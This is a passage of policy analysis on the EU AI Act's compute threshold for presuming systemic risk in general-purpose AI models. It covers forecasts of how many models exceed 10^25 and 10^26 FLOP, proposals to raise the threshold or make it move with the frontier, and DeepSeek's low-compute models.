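The December threshold covered a handful of models when the negotiators chose it. By April 2025 about 30 publicly available models exceeded it, and two exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, as Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reported. Their forecasts, and those in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), rise steeply:

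| Date | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (count) | About 30 | 2 | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2027 | No figure | About 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 | 165 (range 103 to 306) | 81 (range 45 to 148) | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2030 | No figure | Over 200 (scenarios from 61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

Kumar and Manning assumed that the world's total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023. Their totals differ from the number of models the Act will cover, because some developers will never offer their models in the EU and companies that heavily modify existing models may add to the count.

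This growth widens the gap between the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities and its fixed compute presumption. Grok-3 used 46 times the threshold in early 2025. A new model just above 10²⁵ FLOP is now unlikely to match the most advanced models, yet the law presumes that it does. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice covers the upper tier. The experts who led its drafting wrote in July 2025 that they had designed it for only 5 to 15 providers. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, or add criteria based on capabilities.

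The obvious new figure is 10²⁶, which Spain had originally proposed. It would have been too high in 2023, at least as a presumption. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model Epoch AI estimated to exceed it, so for more than a year the compute presumption would have covered no models. By August 2025, when the rules began to apply, it would have covered Grok-3 and probably Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which is close to the coverage the presidency had wanted in October. That coverage would soon have widened, because Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate a tenfold increase takes about 18 months, so raising the threshold once would delay the problem for the Commission by roughly that long.

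A moving threshold would avoid this. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This fits the advice of Erben and colleagues, who think compute thresholds work best for identifying the top 10 to 20 models. But a company would not know its status in advance if a rival's secret training run could change it. An annual adjustment, announced beforehand, would be fairer. Bommasani had pointed to American income tax, where the authorities adjust the brackets each year by a formula based on consumer prices. The Act has no such formula, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, so the Commission must decide on each change.

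Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would also worsen its other weakness, because more very capable models trained with relatively little compute would escape the presumption. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the Act's threshold. Yet R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model built on V3, rivalled OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests in January 2025. Erben and colleagues explain that the link between training compute and capability has weakened as developers have turned to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

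Evaluations could catch such models and have improved since Bommasani judged them immature. One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* combines scores from many benchmarks into a simple overall measure of capability, which regulators could use to identify models as capable as the best. The Act allows the Commission to add such benchmarks by delegated act. But in February 2026 the Commission put the criteria for designating models among its lower priorities, according to an internal document seen by Bertuzzi (2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*). Two months later, it had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and several governments had asked it to and tens more models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated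 regulatory threshold a looming test*).
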